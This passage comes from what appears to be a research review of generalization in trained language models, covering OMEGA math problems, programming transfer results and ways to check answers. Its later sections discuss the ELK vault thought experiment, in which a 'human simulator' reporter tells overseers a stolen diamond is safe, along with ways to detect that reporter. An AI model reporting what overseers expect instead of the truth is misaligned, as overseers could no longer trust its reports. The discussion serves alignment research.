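$$-36x^3 + 272x^2 - 412x - 240 = 0.$$

Its roots are 3, 5 and $-4/9$, and one can find them by testing fractions whose numerators divide 240 and whose denominators divide 36. The matching test problem is

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0.$$

No fraction solves this equation, so a model that kept testing fractions would never find the answer. Substituting $x = t - 2/t$ makes most of the terms cancel and leaves $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$ with solutions 8 and $-4$. Both give $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4}$, or about 0.196. After training, accuracy on problems like this stayed near zero in most settings, even as accuracy on the familiar problems rose.

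The near-zero score on these new-strategy problems can hide differences between them. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports testing 7-billion-parameter models on 100 of the problems, with 32 attempts at each. The base model already solved 42 and no version solved another 34, which left only about 24 on which further training could make a visible difference. A strategy missing from the fine-tuning data may also have appeared in the pretraining data, so *OMEGA* can't show whether a model would invent a method that nobody had written down.

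In programming, models also struggled with new strategies, but they combined skills better than in *OMEGA*. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. They could combine features they had learned separately, but accuracy stayed near zero on qualitatively new motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. The paper's explanation is that a program can join two modules without a new idea, whereas *OMEGA*'s combinations require one.

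More varied training seems to help somewhat. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two sets of 50,000 worked solutions to *OMEGA* problems, one chosen for varied strategies and the other for similar ones. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% of the test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 39.4% for the other model. But the reinforcement learning included problems from the same pool as the test, so the strategies needed for the test weren't entirely new to the models.

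### How far one lesson reaches

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured transfer by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems and testing it on variants that shared less and less with the originals. To compare two kinds of training fairly, they used versions of the model from each that solved about 60% of the original problems. They also tried putting the original problem's solution in the prompt instead of training the model.

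| Test problems | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on solutions | Original solution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original problems, in Python | 26% | 60% | 61% | 65% |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24% | 54% | 41% | 57% |
| The same task with a new story | 29% | 38% | 31% | 63% |
| Different problems in the same category | 24% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Recent problems with no chosen link | 22% | 35% | 22% | 10% |

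With reinforcement learning, the gain fell from 34 points on the original problems to about 10 on versions where only the story changed. It then stopped falling, and problems in the same category gained no more than unrelated ones, so most of the remaining gain probably came from general practice at programming. There is no sign that the model applied an algorithm from one problem to a different problem of the same kind, though a test with 64 problems per level could miss a small effect.

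Fine-tuning on solutions barely improved performance on problems whose story had changed. Zhang and colleagues categorized the errors and found that the fine-tuned model had learned to choose suitable algorithms for the original problems, but went back to choosing unsuitable ones when the same tasks were given new stories. Its choice of method depended on the wording of the problem, as it did for the planning models.

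They also tried teaching the method mildly, by adding pseudocode or the key idea to each problem during reinforcement learning. These hints are text in the prompt, unlike the step-by-step targets in neural algorithmic reasoning. The model reached 60% on the original problems in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. At that point it did about as well as the model without hints on the closest test problems but worse on the two most distant kinds. The hints may have tied learning more closely to the particular problems, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But the model with hints had done less than half as much training, and the other model's extra practice might explain much of the difference. Comparing the models after equal training would help separate the two explanations.

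### When replacement is better

Persistence gives people a reason to trust an answer only if the persisting method still works. It doesn't on the quintic equation above, and the human simulator shows how badly it can go wrong. Even a method that remains correct can become impractical. In *OMEGA*'s word-counting problem, casework for words of length $n$ made from three letters has to consider each possible combination of letter counts, and there are

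$$\frac{(n+2)(n+1)}{2} - 3$$

of them, or 18 for $n = 5$ and 228 for $n = 20$. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of cases, it will get through all of them about 83% of the time at $n = 5$ and 10% at $n = 20$. Counting all the strings and subtracting three takes the same few steps at any length. A developer who forced the model to keep using casework would be paying for familiarity with wrong answers.

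A human method can also suit a network poorly. The networks that sorted well without hints probably worked in parallel instead of inserting one number at a time. Zhou and colleagues tried a natural-looking scratchpad for finding the most common symbol in a string, and it made longer strings harder.

Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might be much more expensive to train. If so, developers who insisted on steps people understand would give up performance, and other developers might not insist on such steps.

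So replacing the old method is welcome when people have separate grounds for trusting the new one, such as the proof they have for counting words. Without a proof, they can compare the two methods on problems that both can solve, but agreement there is weak evidence that the new method can be trusted, as the two ways of adding showed. Better answers on a few hard problems aren't enough either, because the new method may fail on others.

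### Checks that need no reference method

Some answers can be tested without knowing how anyone should find them. Anyone can put 0.196 into the quintic and see that it comes out very close to zero. When every answer can be checked like this, the model's method hardly matters. The check is more useful as a sample, when developers can afford to verify only some of the hard answers. If a share $r$ of the answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $m$ random checks is

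$$(1 - r)^m.$$

With $r = 1\%$ and $m = 300$, that probability is about 5%, so 300 checks that find no errors are fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong, but they don't tell us about kinds of problems whose answers can't be checked.

In the vault example, the consequence must also be one that the AI's plan hasn't arranged. The camera picture fails this condition. Inspecting the vault at random is better, as long as developers don't also train on the results, because that would reward a reporter for predicting what inspectors will find. Even then, a convincing fake diamond would pass an ordinary inspection.

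Another check is to make problems harder very gradually and watch for a sudden change in the model's answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest that followed Christiano and colleagues' report, describes one such proposal. A thief puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that, so the tenth takes about two milliseconds and happens between two frames. What happens in the vault is nearly the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator would give nearly the same answers about both, but the human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe".

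The Alignment Research Center replies that a small change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but changes little of its text. An honest reporter's answers would then change suddenly too, so a penalty for sudden changes could favour the wrong reporter.

The example also shows why a stable mechanism isn't enough. The human simulator uses the same computation on all ten attempts, and only its answer changes. If researchers measured only whether the circuit stayed the same, as Sun's circuit stability does for sums of different lengths, they could conclude that nothing had gone wrong. They would also need to check the answers and have some reason to expect them to change smoothly.

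Checking for stability is better at showing where a model stops using an established method. Researchers could find a mechanism on easy problems, repeat the same interchange intervention as the problems get harder, and note where the predicted effect disappears. They don't need the answer to the hard problem, as long as they can predict from the known method how swapping one value should change the next step. The test doesn't show whether the method that takes over is any better.

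Sun and colleagues saw a similar change in the written working of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. They took problems on which it gave the wrong rank for a matrix and had another model label each line of the working. Calculation made up about 65% of the text for the smallest matrices but under 40% for the largest, where guesses about the answer had replaced much of it. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those for the smallest matrices, so checking them one by one would have missed the problem. However, the sample included only problems the model got wrong, and the written steps may not match the computation behind them.

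None of these experiments examined a model's internals on the hard problems. Sun and colleagues and the planning researchers scored answers and read the written working, and Zhang and colleagues classified the errors in programs. The reporter and the human simulator remain a thought experiment. Nobody has yet supervised a model's internal method during training and then examined the model's mechanism on problems that need a different method.
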